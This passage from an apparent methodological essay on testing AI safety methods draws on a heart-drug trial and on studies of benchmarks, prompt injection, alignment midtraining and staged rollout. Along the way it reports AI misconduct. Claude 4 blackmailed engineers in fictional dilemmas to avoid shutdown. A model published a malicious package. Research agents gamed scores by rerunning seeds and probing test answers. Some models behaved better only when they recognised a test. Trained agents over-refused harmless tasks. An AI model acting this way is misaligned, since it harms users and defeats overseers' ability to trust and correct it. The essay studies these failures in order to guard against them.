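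The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients with few or no symptoms. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo.

The patients taking encainide or flecainide died more often than those on a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) reported 56 deaths among 730 patients on these drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on a placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported that in the final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on a placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

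The researchers had randomised only patients whose heartbeats had responded to treatment, so the extra deaths occurred among people for whom the drugs had apparently worked, judging by the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about the cause. They think the most important reason surrogates mislead is that treatments have unintended effects unrelated to the disease.

### How far the comparison goes

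A developer that adopts a training method because it improves a benchmark score is in much the same position as the doctors who prescribed these drugs. It has an easy measurement and a plausible theory of why the measurement matters, and millions of people may use the resulting model before anyone checks the real outcome. Training can also have unintended effects.

Many safety tests measure something closer to the harm than an irregular heartbeat is to death. When testers watch a model publish a malicious package in a simulation, they observe the harmful act itself, and the main uncertainty is whether the simulation resembles real use. A multiple-choice quiz about ethics is much further from any harm. Developers can rely less on surrogates, which are measures that stand in for the harm, by preferring tests that record what a model does.

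The final outcome is harder for AI developers to measure than for doctors. Deaths are easy to count, and they were common enough among these heart patients that about 1,500 people were enough to detect the harm. If a safety method raised serious incidents by the same proportion, from 3.0 to 7.7 per million tasks, a developer would need nearly 4 million tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The developer would also have to notice every incident. A harmful safety method could therefore stay in use much longer than a harmful heart drug.

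One failed surrogate also doesn't discredit the others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that some doctors applied the arrhythmia trial's results too broadly, extending them without direct evidence to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a benchmark that misled a developer about one method may still be informative about another.

Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, then measuring the real outcome in that trial unless researchers have rigorously validated the surrogate. A developer can do roughly the same by using quick benchmarks to discard weak methods, testing the remaining ones on realistic tasks, and continuing to count incidents after adopting one.

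### Scores that rise with capability

A test of whether a model can spot manipulative requests rewards careful reading, so a more capable model will score higher even if it is just as likely to help a criminal. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites research by Ren and colleagues, who found that most safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability, a problem they called "safetywashing".

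Suppose that across past models, a safety score has risen by half a point for every point of general capability. If the next model gains 10 points in capability and 8 in safety, the developer should have expected 5 of those 8 points without any new safety method. Comparing a new model with last year's therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of greater capability. Training the models being compared from the same checkpoint removes most of this problem, unless the method itself changes capability.

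Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks predict how a model responds to bad incentives. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning in three environments with three random seeds. Simulated users rated the models' answers, and half wanted approval for something unwise or agreement with their politics. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether she should start smoking to stay thin. A model could earn high ratings from such users by encouraging them, or by harmless means such as asking questions. The team measured how much more harmful or flattering each model's answers were to these users than to the other users.

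Comparing this measure with scores on seven safety benchmarks gives 21 correlations across the three environments. Only three were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Two of these involved the same benchmark, DiscrimEval, and models that scored better on it exploited users less in one environment but more in another. The third involved a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinions. It predicted harm well (a correlation of −0.87) in an environment where the models had to infer from a user's tone that the user wanted approval.

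These results suggest a developer should not assume that a model with a good benchmark score will stay safe in later training. They don't show that the other benchmarks are useless, because a study of 11 models would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about two-thirds of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails in 1% of the tests it recognises and 6% of those it doesn't, and it recognises 60% of them. Its measured failure rate is

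0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%.

If a new safety method only makes the model better at recognising tests, so that it recognises 90% of them, the measured failure rate falls to 1.5%. The method appears to have halved the failure rate, but the model still fails in 6% of cases in real use.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated throughout the PyPI attack. One incident can't prove that this belief caused the attack, but it shows why a developer can't assume that models always behave their best in tests. If a model is more reckless in obvious simulations, its test scores will overstate its failure rate in ordinary use, but it will still be dangerous whenever it mistakes reality for a simulation.

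Developers can search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested and compare how often they appear in the two groups of a trial. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it. The tests it recognises are also likely to be cruder, so a gap in scores between recognised and unrecognised tests may have other causes.

Evaluators can check more reliably by preparing two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary use. For example, the existing method might fail in 3% of the obvious versions and 4% of the realistic ones, while the new method fails in 1% and 4%. In that case, the new method has improved behaviour only when the task is recognisable as a test. Records of real use are good material for the realistic versions.

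### Methods that teach a surface pattern

Some safety training teaches a model to react to the wording of the requests in its examples instead of whether those requests are harmful. The invented figures below compare a method that taught a model to recognise harmful requests with one that taught it to recognise suspicious words.

| Kind of request | Refused after learning about harm | Refused after learning about wording |
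|---|---|---|
| Harmful, suspicious wording | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, plain wording | 93% | 30% |
| Harmless, suspicious wording | 4% | 60% |
| Harmless, plain wording | 3% | 3% |

A benchmark that contains only the first and last kinds of request can't distinguish the two methods. A trial should therefore include all four.

Li and Zhao argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) that this problem can make safety training worse than none. Their position paper draws on their earlier experiments with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Attackers can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and developers train models to reject such instructions. In the paper's main example, a model trained this way rejects more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But when it has a tool that can delete user accounts, it obeys hidden deletion requests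 78% of the time if they lack the wording of familiar attacks, whereas the model without this training refuses them.

The trained models also rejected harmless work. They failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. Because the software kept retrying after a refusal, the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

These failures are serious, but several of the paper's figures are worst cases, and they concern only training against hidden instructions. They show that a particular defence can do harm while its benchmark score improves. Attackers also adapt to defences, so a score on a fixed set of known attacks can overstate how much protection a defence gives.

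### Harm that nobody measures

A safety method may reduce the harm that a benchmark measures but increase another kind. Suppose a new method lowers harmful answers from 50 to 20 per 10,000 tasks but raises unauthorised actions from 30 to 70. A benchmark for harmful answers would show a large improvement, even though total failures rose from 80 to 90, much as total deaths rose slightly in the cholesterol trials.

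Li and Zhao argue that refusal scores miss the most common failures of agents. These scores record only whether a request was malicious and whether the model refused it. If a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, an agent that uses a tool limited to that folder gets the same score as one that uses a tool with access to the user's whole account. In their earlier experiments with leading models, even the best model chose the wrong skill in more than a third of selections. Models completed fewer than 15% of requests using only the authority the task required, even though nobody was attacking them.

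Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the text the agent reads doesn't contain the limits of its authority. They want a separate program to compare each action with the user's permissions. They also see their evidence as a reason to remove the defences that developers train into models.

Li and Zhao's conclusion is too strong. Users often state limits in their instructions, and in the account-deletion example the untrained model refused, so the text must have contained some grounds for refusing. The argument is more convincing for limits that nobody has written down. A permission check looks like a good addition to training, but they report no trial that would justify replacing training with it.

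### Safety measures that backfire

The same safety measure may help in one setting and do harm in another. The psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui tested this with simulated groups in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026). In the first study, ten AI agents played residents of an institution whose supervisor pressed them towards sexual coercion and silence over 15 turns. The number of agents given an English instruction to refuse harm and protect vulnerable people varied from none to all ten. Fukui ran 150 simulations, half in English and half in Japanese.

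He scored each simulation with an index that rose with sexual words and written private thoughts and fell with protective words. As the number of instructed agents increased from zero to ten, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. In a second study of 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, the instruction lowered the index in eight languages. Across the other eight, the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

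The index probably does not measure harm. The difference between the two groups of languages came only from private thoughts, and the groups did not differ significantly in sexual or protective language. An agent that thinks privately while someone pressures it is not obviously behaving badly. When the supervisor imposed intimacy, the instructed agents refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. Fukui objects that the Japanese refusals were vague appeals to the group, while English-speaking agents more often defended particular people. That difference could matter, but showing that it does would require a direct measure, such as whether the coercion stopped.

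His second index, for "dissociation", has a worse problem because its formula adds points for protective language and subtracts them for sexual content, so an instruction that works as intended automatically raises the index. The index rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages, and Fukui treats this as a hidden harm.

The research has other limitations. The safety measure was an instruction, not training. The first study was exploratory, although the paper's abstract calls all four studies preregistered. An AI model translated the materials for the 16-language study, and no native speakers reviewed them. The last study compared three model families and found the improvement in English across them, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. The research is a good reason to test safety methods in every major language people will use with the model, but it is weak evidence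 that safety instructions do harm in Japanese.

A method can lower the average failure rate across languages while making a model more dangerous in one of them. Suppose it lowers the failure rate from 10% to 4% in English, which accounts for 80% of use, and raises it from 10% to 16% in Japanese, which accounts for the other 20%. The overall rate falls from 10% to 6.4%.

Eshuijs and colleagues found a clearer reversal, but it concerned model size. Larger models exploited users less when acting as therapists (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more when acting as general advisers (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). Telling the advisers to act as therapists was enough to remove the positive correlation. When the team also labelled the vulnerable users and made every user write in the same style, the results were close to those for the therapists. Larger models seem to be better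 at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle hints.

The paper's title says that whether safety training helps or harms depends on the environment, but the team compared models with and without such training only in the therapist environment. There, two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models did little or no harm. Safety training probably protected the chat models, although they also differ in other ways from models without chat training. Nobody has shown that safety training would do harm in the other two environments.

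A clean test result before reinforcement learning would not have shown which models were at risk. Three of the Qwen models started with no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users, but after training, one of them ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family. The models were small and the users were simulated, so the effect may differ in leading models with real users.

### Side effects to measure

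Every trial of a safety method should measure usefulness, over-refusal, capability and the readability of the model's reasoning, because a method can improve its safety score while making any of them worse.

The developer can measure usefulness by having blinded reviewers compare answers to ordinary requests and by checking how often the model finishes real tasks. A model that never refuses may still give vague answers or stop work early.

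Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The developer should measure it on both everyday requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and over whole tasks as well as single answers. If an agent wrongly refuses 2% of steps and one refusal ends the task, it will fail 33% of harmless 20-step tasks.

A loss of general capability can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment in 10 of 100 tasks and succeeds in 8. After training with a new method, it still tries in 10 but succeeds in only 5, so it has become less competent without becoming better behaved. The developer should therefore count attempts and successes separately, and give models trained with the old and new methods the same tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning.

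If monitors rely on a model's reasoning, that reasoning has to remain readable under the new technique. Li and Zhao report that models trained against hidden instructions cut their chains of thought short on harmless tasks, even when they didn't refuse. Length is only a rough guide, because a long chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an action. A better test is to add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. If the hint is mentioned in 120 of 200 cases with the existing method and 40 of 200 with the new one, the new method has made the model much harder to monitor, whatever its safety score.

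Four extra measures make a trial harder to pass, so the developer has to allow for them when choosing the trial's size. If a method with no side effects has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. The developer will then often reject a safer method because of side effects it doesn't have. A trial large enough to raise the chance to 95% per test brings the total to 81%.

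## Whether a result survives selection and the move to production

A new safety method can win a well-run trial on sensible tests and still perform worse than expected after a developer adopts it. One common reason is that the developer picked it as the best of many candidates, so its score probably includes some good luck. Another is that production, where the developer trains and runs the models people use, differs from the setting of the trial.

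### The best of many

Suppose a team tests 150 new methods and none of them has any effect, so any measured improvement is due to chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 150 will on average appear about 2.6 standard errors better than no treatment. With a standard error of 3 points, that is about 8 points. An improvement that large would easily pass an ordinary significance test, but such a test is meant for a single method, and the best of 150 useless methods passes it about 98% of the time.

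Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually good as well as lucky. Suppose the true effects of the 150 methods vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error is still 3 points. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 points, and the best one will measure about 9.6 points on average. Its true effect will average only

9.6 × 2² / (2² + 3²) ≈ 2.9 points.

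The team is right to pick this method, because one chosen at random would have an expected effect of zero. But if it uses the measured improvement of 9.6 points to decide whether switching is worthwhile, it will overestimate the method's effect more than threefold. If the team tests four times as many cases, which halves the standard error, the winner's measured improvement will be only about 6.6 points, but its true effect will average 4.2, higher than with the smaller test.

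Selection usually inflates the new method's score more than the existing one's. The existing method may once have been selected in a similar way, but people have since observed it in use, and those later results had no part in choosing it. A reviewer who sees only the new method's score from the selection should therefore ask how many candidates it was chosen from.

### Ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents invented safety training methods. The study shows how a team can search through many candidates and still get useful evidence. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30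 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared a ranking of all the methods tried so far and could build on each other's code.

The benchmarks averaged about 200 test cases each, few enough for a method to score well by luck. The overall score reduced this risk because it was the geometric mean of the share of the safety gap that a method closed on each benchmark, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. If there are four benchmarks with independent errors, a useless method will appear to improve on all four only 1 time in 16. Among 150 useless methods, about nine would still appear to do so.

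Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The one for prompt injection tested a model using software tools, unlike the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The one for power seeking was closer to the original tests and consisted of new games from a benchmark already in use. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect on these benchmarks, this would happen about once in 1,000 times.

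The team then applied one leading method per failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted. It also audited the trained models with Petri, the tool that stages tempting conversations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

Chen and colleagues warn that the winning search score is biased upwards, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The held-out benchmarks and audits are better evidence of how much the methods help. They make it very likely that the methods reduce these failures beyond the tests used in the search. But most of these comparisons are with an untrained model, so they provide little evidence on whether a developer should replace an existing method.

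Two side experiments show why the extra tests were necessary. In one, the agents optimised a single benchmark, and the resulting method didn't generalise. In the other, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. For sycophancy, the winning method from that search matched or beat the ordinary search's winner on the search benchmarks but did worse in the audits. A developer that looked only at the search scores could have chosen the worse method.

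The agents also exploited luck deliberately. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A rerun reached the top three of a ranking, but the team never reported a method from a cheating attempt as the winner. Human researchers can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat, for example by rerunning a method because its first score looked disappointing. Repeating a run is good practice if researchers average the two results instead of keeping only the new one.

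### When a held-out test is no longer clean

A held-out test gives an unbiased score only if nobody uses it to choose the method. Suppose a team has five finalists, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 held-out cases. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.1 points, and the lowest of the five will on average be about 1.2 standard errors below the true rate. The team will pick that finalist and report a failure rate of about 7.5%.

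This is why researchers distinguish between a validation set, which they use to choose between finished candidates, and a test set, which they use once to measure the winner. A test set becomes a validation set when its results are used to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to decide which leading method to audit, and they note that this made the benchmarks a validation set for that choice. The Petri audits played no part in the choice, so they were the clean test. This was not true of the project's Opus 4.8 experiment, where the audit also guided the search.

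*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulated the effect of using the same data to choose a variant of a candidate and to approve it. Each trial had 64 variants, none good enough to adopt. When the simulated researcher chose a variant using separate data, the test wrongly approved it in 0.052% of 100,000 trials. When the researcher chose the variant that did best on the test data and approved it on the same data, the error rate was 3.802%. Testing that variant again on new data reduced the rate to 0.063%. A developer can therefore use test results to improve its method, as long as it then tests the improved version on cases that played no part in the change.

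If a team changes its method ten times after hearing that it failed the final test, that test has become another benchmark for choosing the method, even if nobody on the team has seen the questions. A developer can therefore keep several sets of unseen cases and retire each one after using it. It should also limit who receives the scores.

### Candidates that arrive one after another

Developers often test one candidate, perhaps adopt it, and then develop the next one from the result. If each useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64% of the time. After a mistaken adoption, the next candidate has to beat a worse method and probably inherits some of its features. In Guo's simulation of this process with no good candidates, a test that was sound for each candidate separately led to at least one mistaken adoption by the 500th candidate 99.9% of the time.

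Guo's remedy treats evidence as winnings in a series of bets against the claim that the new method is no better. In a simplified version, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and tests two models, one trained with each method, on the same cases. The stake grows by half if only the new model behaves safely (a win), halves if only the old one does (a loss), and otherwise stays the same. If the new model is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 13 wins and 3 losses, the stake is about 24, so a developer that had set a threshold of 20 could stop testing.

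The developer can check the stake after every case without making mistakes more likely. With an ordinary significance test, a developer that checks after every case and stops at the first significant result will approve much more than 5% of useless methods.

To control mistakes across all the candidates, the developer raises the threshold for later ones. One of the rules Guo uses sets the threshold for candidate number t at

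1 / (α × γₜ × (R + 1)),

where α is the highest tolerable false discovery rate (the expected share of adoptions that are mistakes), R is the number of adoptions so far, and γₜ is candidate t's portion of an error budget whose portions add up to at most 1. If α is 5% and γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the first candidate needs a stake of 40. The tenth needs 2,200 if the developer has adopted nothing so far, or 440 if it has adopted four candidates. The difference in evidence is smaller than it sounds, because the stake grows by multiplication. Ten straight wins are enough to reach 40, and 19 are enough to reach 2,200.

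Guo also requires a candidate to pass in every environment the developer named beforehand. In the main simulation, some changes improved the score in a development environment but worsened it in a second one. A procedure that controlled errors correctly but tested only in the development environment had a false discovery rate of 62%, counting as false every adoption that didn't improve performance enough in both environments. Guo's procedures tested in both and made no false adoptions in 5,000 simulated searches.

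Guo's cautious procedures accepted only 20% to 25% of the candidates that really were better in both environments. A simpler rule, which compared average results in both environments without the error control, accepted 87% of them, with a false discovery rate of 3.4%. It also led to better performance in the second environment, 0.705 on Guo's scale compared with at most 0.657 for Guo's procedures. In this simulation, most of the benefit came from testing in the second environment. Strict error control would be more valuable if good candidates were rarer or if a false adoption could be disastrous, but the false discovery rate counts adopting a slightly worse method and adopting a disastrous one as one mistake each.

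The guarantee also depends on not counting near-duplicate cases as separate evidence. In another of Guo's simulations, the cases came in groups whose members were nearly identical. Useless candidates were approved 73% of the time when each case counted as new evidence, and 1.3% of the time when each group counted as one case. A safety test with many rewordings of the same request could produce the same error.

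Guo tried the procedures only on simulations and small machine-learning models, and the candidates were finished models. To compare training methods, a developer would have to treat each pair of training runs as one bet. The 13 wins and 3 losses would then require 16 pairs of runs, which is feasible for small models but not for leading ones.

### The weak-to-strong study

A method can pass a clean test in the laboratory and still fail in production. An Anthropic project from April 2026 tried to move a method from one to the other. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles that of people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The study measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

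(strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

The models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

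Part of that result may be due to selection. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Some agents also worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

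The team therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, in mathematics and coding, with a rule that it could adjust their settings but not redesign them. The method with the best score worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgment, which was much worse for code. So the best method's success wasn't only luck on one test set, although this doesn't confirm the figure of 0.97.

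The move to production went worse. The team applied one of its top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the laboratory, to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat answers people found helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Even that gain may be overstated, because it came from the best of several configurations.

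The method used the base model's preferences between answers to correct doubtful labels, but on the production data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. A better implementation might have worked. The result shows that a large effect in the laboratory doesn't guarantee a useful one elsewhere, but it covers only one attempt with one method, which wasn't the one that scored 0.97. The agents' other methods might still work in production.

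Held-out data can also share a flaw with the original data. In the mathematics tests, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the coding tests, they learned to recognise which AI model had written a solution, which helped because some models were right more often than others. Methods that used these shortcuts also did well on the harder problems that the team had set aside, because the team had collected the answers in the same way. A stronger test would use data that other people had collected in a different way.

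### How likely a method is to transfer

In the ten-failure study, by contrast, every selected method kept its advantage on a larger model, but the larger models were also public and the benchmarks stayed the same. In the weak-to-strong study, the team changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the disappointing result. A developer could change them one at a time, for example by first trying the method on production data with the small model. If the effect disappeared then, the developer would have found the problem without paying for a large training run.

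The chance that a method won't transfer matters much more for replacing an existing method than for adding to it. Suppose a model fails in 8% of cases without any safety method and in 4% with the existing one. The new method would lower the rate to 2% if it transferred, and would have no effect if it didn't. If the developer thinks these outcomes are equally likely, replacing the existing method gives an expected failure rate of

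0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%,

which is worse than keeping it. The developer should replace the existing method only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the new one will transfer. If it can use both and the combined failure rate would be 2% when the new method worked and 4% when it didn't, adding the new method gives an expected rate of 3%. Adding would then reduce expected failures even if transfer were unlikely, provided that the new method did no harm.

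An existing method can also stop working when production changes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, revisit an earlier finding that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In its shorter account of the same name, Anthropic mainly blames Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which consisted of chat data with no use of software tools. That was sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat, but it did not carry over to models that act on their own. When the company repeated a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

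A developer whose next model will do a different kind of work therefore has to test both methods on that work.

### Evidence for alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining, which trains a model on documents about how a well-behaved AI acts, is a good test of these ideas because researchers have reached quite different conclusions about it. Its supporters hope it will make a model behave well in situations that later training never covers. That would be valuable because nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation a model will encounter.

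*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most favourable evidence. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial documents in which an AI faced a tempting choice and behaved well. When asked to choose between two actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI, this model chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On topics the documents had not been written to cover, the rates were 6% and 40%.

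The benefit of the extra documents survived some later training. Both models were trained on the same examples of good answers and the same pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, when the prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The models with the extra documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general ability.

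These are large differences, but the questions were short and the models never had to act on their choices. The later training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. The team did not repeat the runs with other seeds because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same kind of documents in a setting closer to production. The test used three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on about 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on a similar number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

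On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On a wider range of chat tests, both kinds of document helped about equally. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI calls these results early and says that using other documents, using more of them, or introducing them earlier in training might work better.

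The similar results for documents about good and bad AI suggest that some of the benefit comes from making a model familiar with the subject, however the AI in the documents behaves. Tice and colleagues also found that, after the later training, their model with extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is surprising but fits this explanation. A trial that compares documents about good behaviour with unrelated text can't separate the effect of the good behaviour from the effect of familiarity with the subject, so it should include a group trained on documents about bad behaviour.

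### Two percent of the examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which the method stops working. In their main experiment, models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained some models on documents about AI dispatchers that followed a charter, a set of rules that ignored cost, and trained the comparison models on the same amount of unrelated text.

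All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In these examples, the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest, so a model could learn either to follow the rules or to save money. The team tested the models on cases where the two aims conflicted. The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter and 37% of the time if it had not.

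The result changed when the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the right answer was the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The table shows how often three models chose the charter's crew.

| Model | Charter documents, no conflicting examples | Unrelated text, no conflicting examples | Charter documents, 2% conflicting | Unrelated text, 2% conflicting |
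|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |

For the largest model, the advantage from midtraining fell from 53 percentage points to 8. For the other two, it fell from 43 and 32 points to almost zero or below. Each figure comes from one training run, so a difference such as 5% against 10% may mean little. But the advantage fell sharply at all three sizes, and the drop is probably too large to be due to the random seed.

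The method is less fragile than the 2% figure makes it sound, because the other 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer either aim. Every example that did distinguish the two aims pointed towards saving money, so learning from those examples was a sensible response to the training. But a developer may not know that its training data contains such examples. A faulty grader that rewards a model for cutting corners in a few tasks could have the same effect.

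The largest model still explained the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as before. A developer that tested only what the model said about its values in ordinary conversation would have missed the change and approved both versions.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that later training never demonstrated. They trained models on examples that always followed the charter but involved only five of its seven rules. All the models learned those five. For the two missing rules, midtraining on text about the charter raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

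An increase from 19% to 53% is a large improvement over no midtraining, but a model that breaks a rule almost half the time does not follow it reliably. In an experiment with the 12-billion-parameter model and the examples in which both aims agreed, documents that included worked examples of the charter raised adherence from 22% to 65%, while documents with only general descriptions raised it to 37%. The 37% result matters more because the hope is that midtraining will cover behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

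The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In another model, midtraining increased adherence by 34 percentage points when the later training used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team also invented a version of Python with unusual rules. As models learned from examples of some of these rules, they followed the rules without examples less often.

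### What each side's evidence covers

Two other studies from 2026 are favourable. As Baines and colleagues summarise them, Chloe Li and colleagues found in *Model Spec midtraining* that documents about a model's intended behaviour can shape what it learns from later examples, and Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Anthropic's constitution improved behaviour on agentic tests outside the training. The improvement in the second study could survive later reinforcement learning. That study is the closest of the favourable ones to a developer's real decision because it concerns Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic also had an interest in the method it was evaluating.

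These findings contradict the stress test less directly than they seem to. Baines and colleagues also found that midtraining can steer a model when the later examples leave its aims open, which is close to what Li and colleagues found. The stress test's bad results came mostly from conditions the favourable studies may not have included, such as conflicting examples and rules without demonstrations. Differences in the documents may explain some of the remaining disagreement. For example, OpenAI used stories about fictional AI systems, while Anthropic used material about the principles it wants Claude to follow.

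The stress test's results may not transfer to production either. The test used invented tasks, a few families of public models and mostly one run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect leading developers to have more effective versions of the method that they haven't published. So neither a failure in this test nor a success with 6.9-billion-parameter models proves whether midtraining works at Anthropic.

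The studies support adding alignment midtraining to thorough later training more than they support replacing any of that training with it. A developer who dropped demonstrations of some behaviour because the documents already describe it would be relying on the weakest part of the evidence. It could find out more by using its own training system to produce four small models, one trained with the documents, one with the demonstrations, one with both and one with neither. It should test them after all the later training is complete, on tasks where the model has to act. Repeating the comparison with a few deliberately conflicting examples would show how much the result depends on clean data.

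## Adopting in stages and the ethics of withholding a promising method

A developer with a promising method such as alignment midtraining can adopt it in stages instead of rejecting it or switching to it all at once. Before starting, the developer fixes the conditions for going on or going back. This limits the damage a bad method can do, but it also keeps a good one from some of the people it would have protected.

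### From the first trial to retirement

| Stage | What must be shown to go on | What sends the developer back |
|---|---|---|
| Offline trial, without users | Lower expected loss, and no disaster in a broad search | The benefit disappears on fresh cases, or side effects exceed a set limit |
| Use beside the existing method, inside the company | Both methods together do at least as well as the old one alone | The methods interfere with each other, or ordinary work suffers |
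| Limited release of both to a few users | Failures are no more common than among other users | Failures reach a set number, or one failure of an especially serious kind occurs |
| Full use of both | The benefit lasts for months and holds in every major language and product | The failure rate rises as attackers adapt or the model changes |
| Retirement of the old method | The new method is good enough alone on the current model | Failures that the old method used to prevent come back |

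In the second stage, a new filter can start by only recording what it would have blocked. A training method can't be tested this way, so the developer has to train a model with both methods and let its own staff use the model.

Conditions for returning to the old method work best as numbers set in advance, because a developer that chooses the limit after seeing the count can usually find a reason to continue. Suppose the limited release covers 100,000 conversations a week, and the developer would expect to detect 10 failures among them with the old method alone. It decides to withdraw the new method if it detects 18 or more in a week. If the new method makes no difference, chance alone will trigger this rule in about 1.4% of weeks. If the new method doubles the failure rate, the rule has a 70% chance of being triggered in the first week and a 91% chance within two.

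OpenAI's safety reviews before internal use and before release form part of a staged adoption process, but a model could pass them even if one of its safety methods no longer had any effect.

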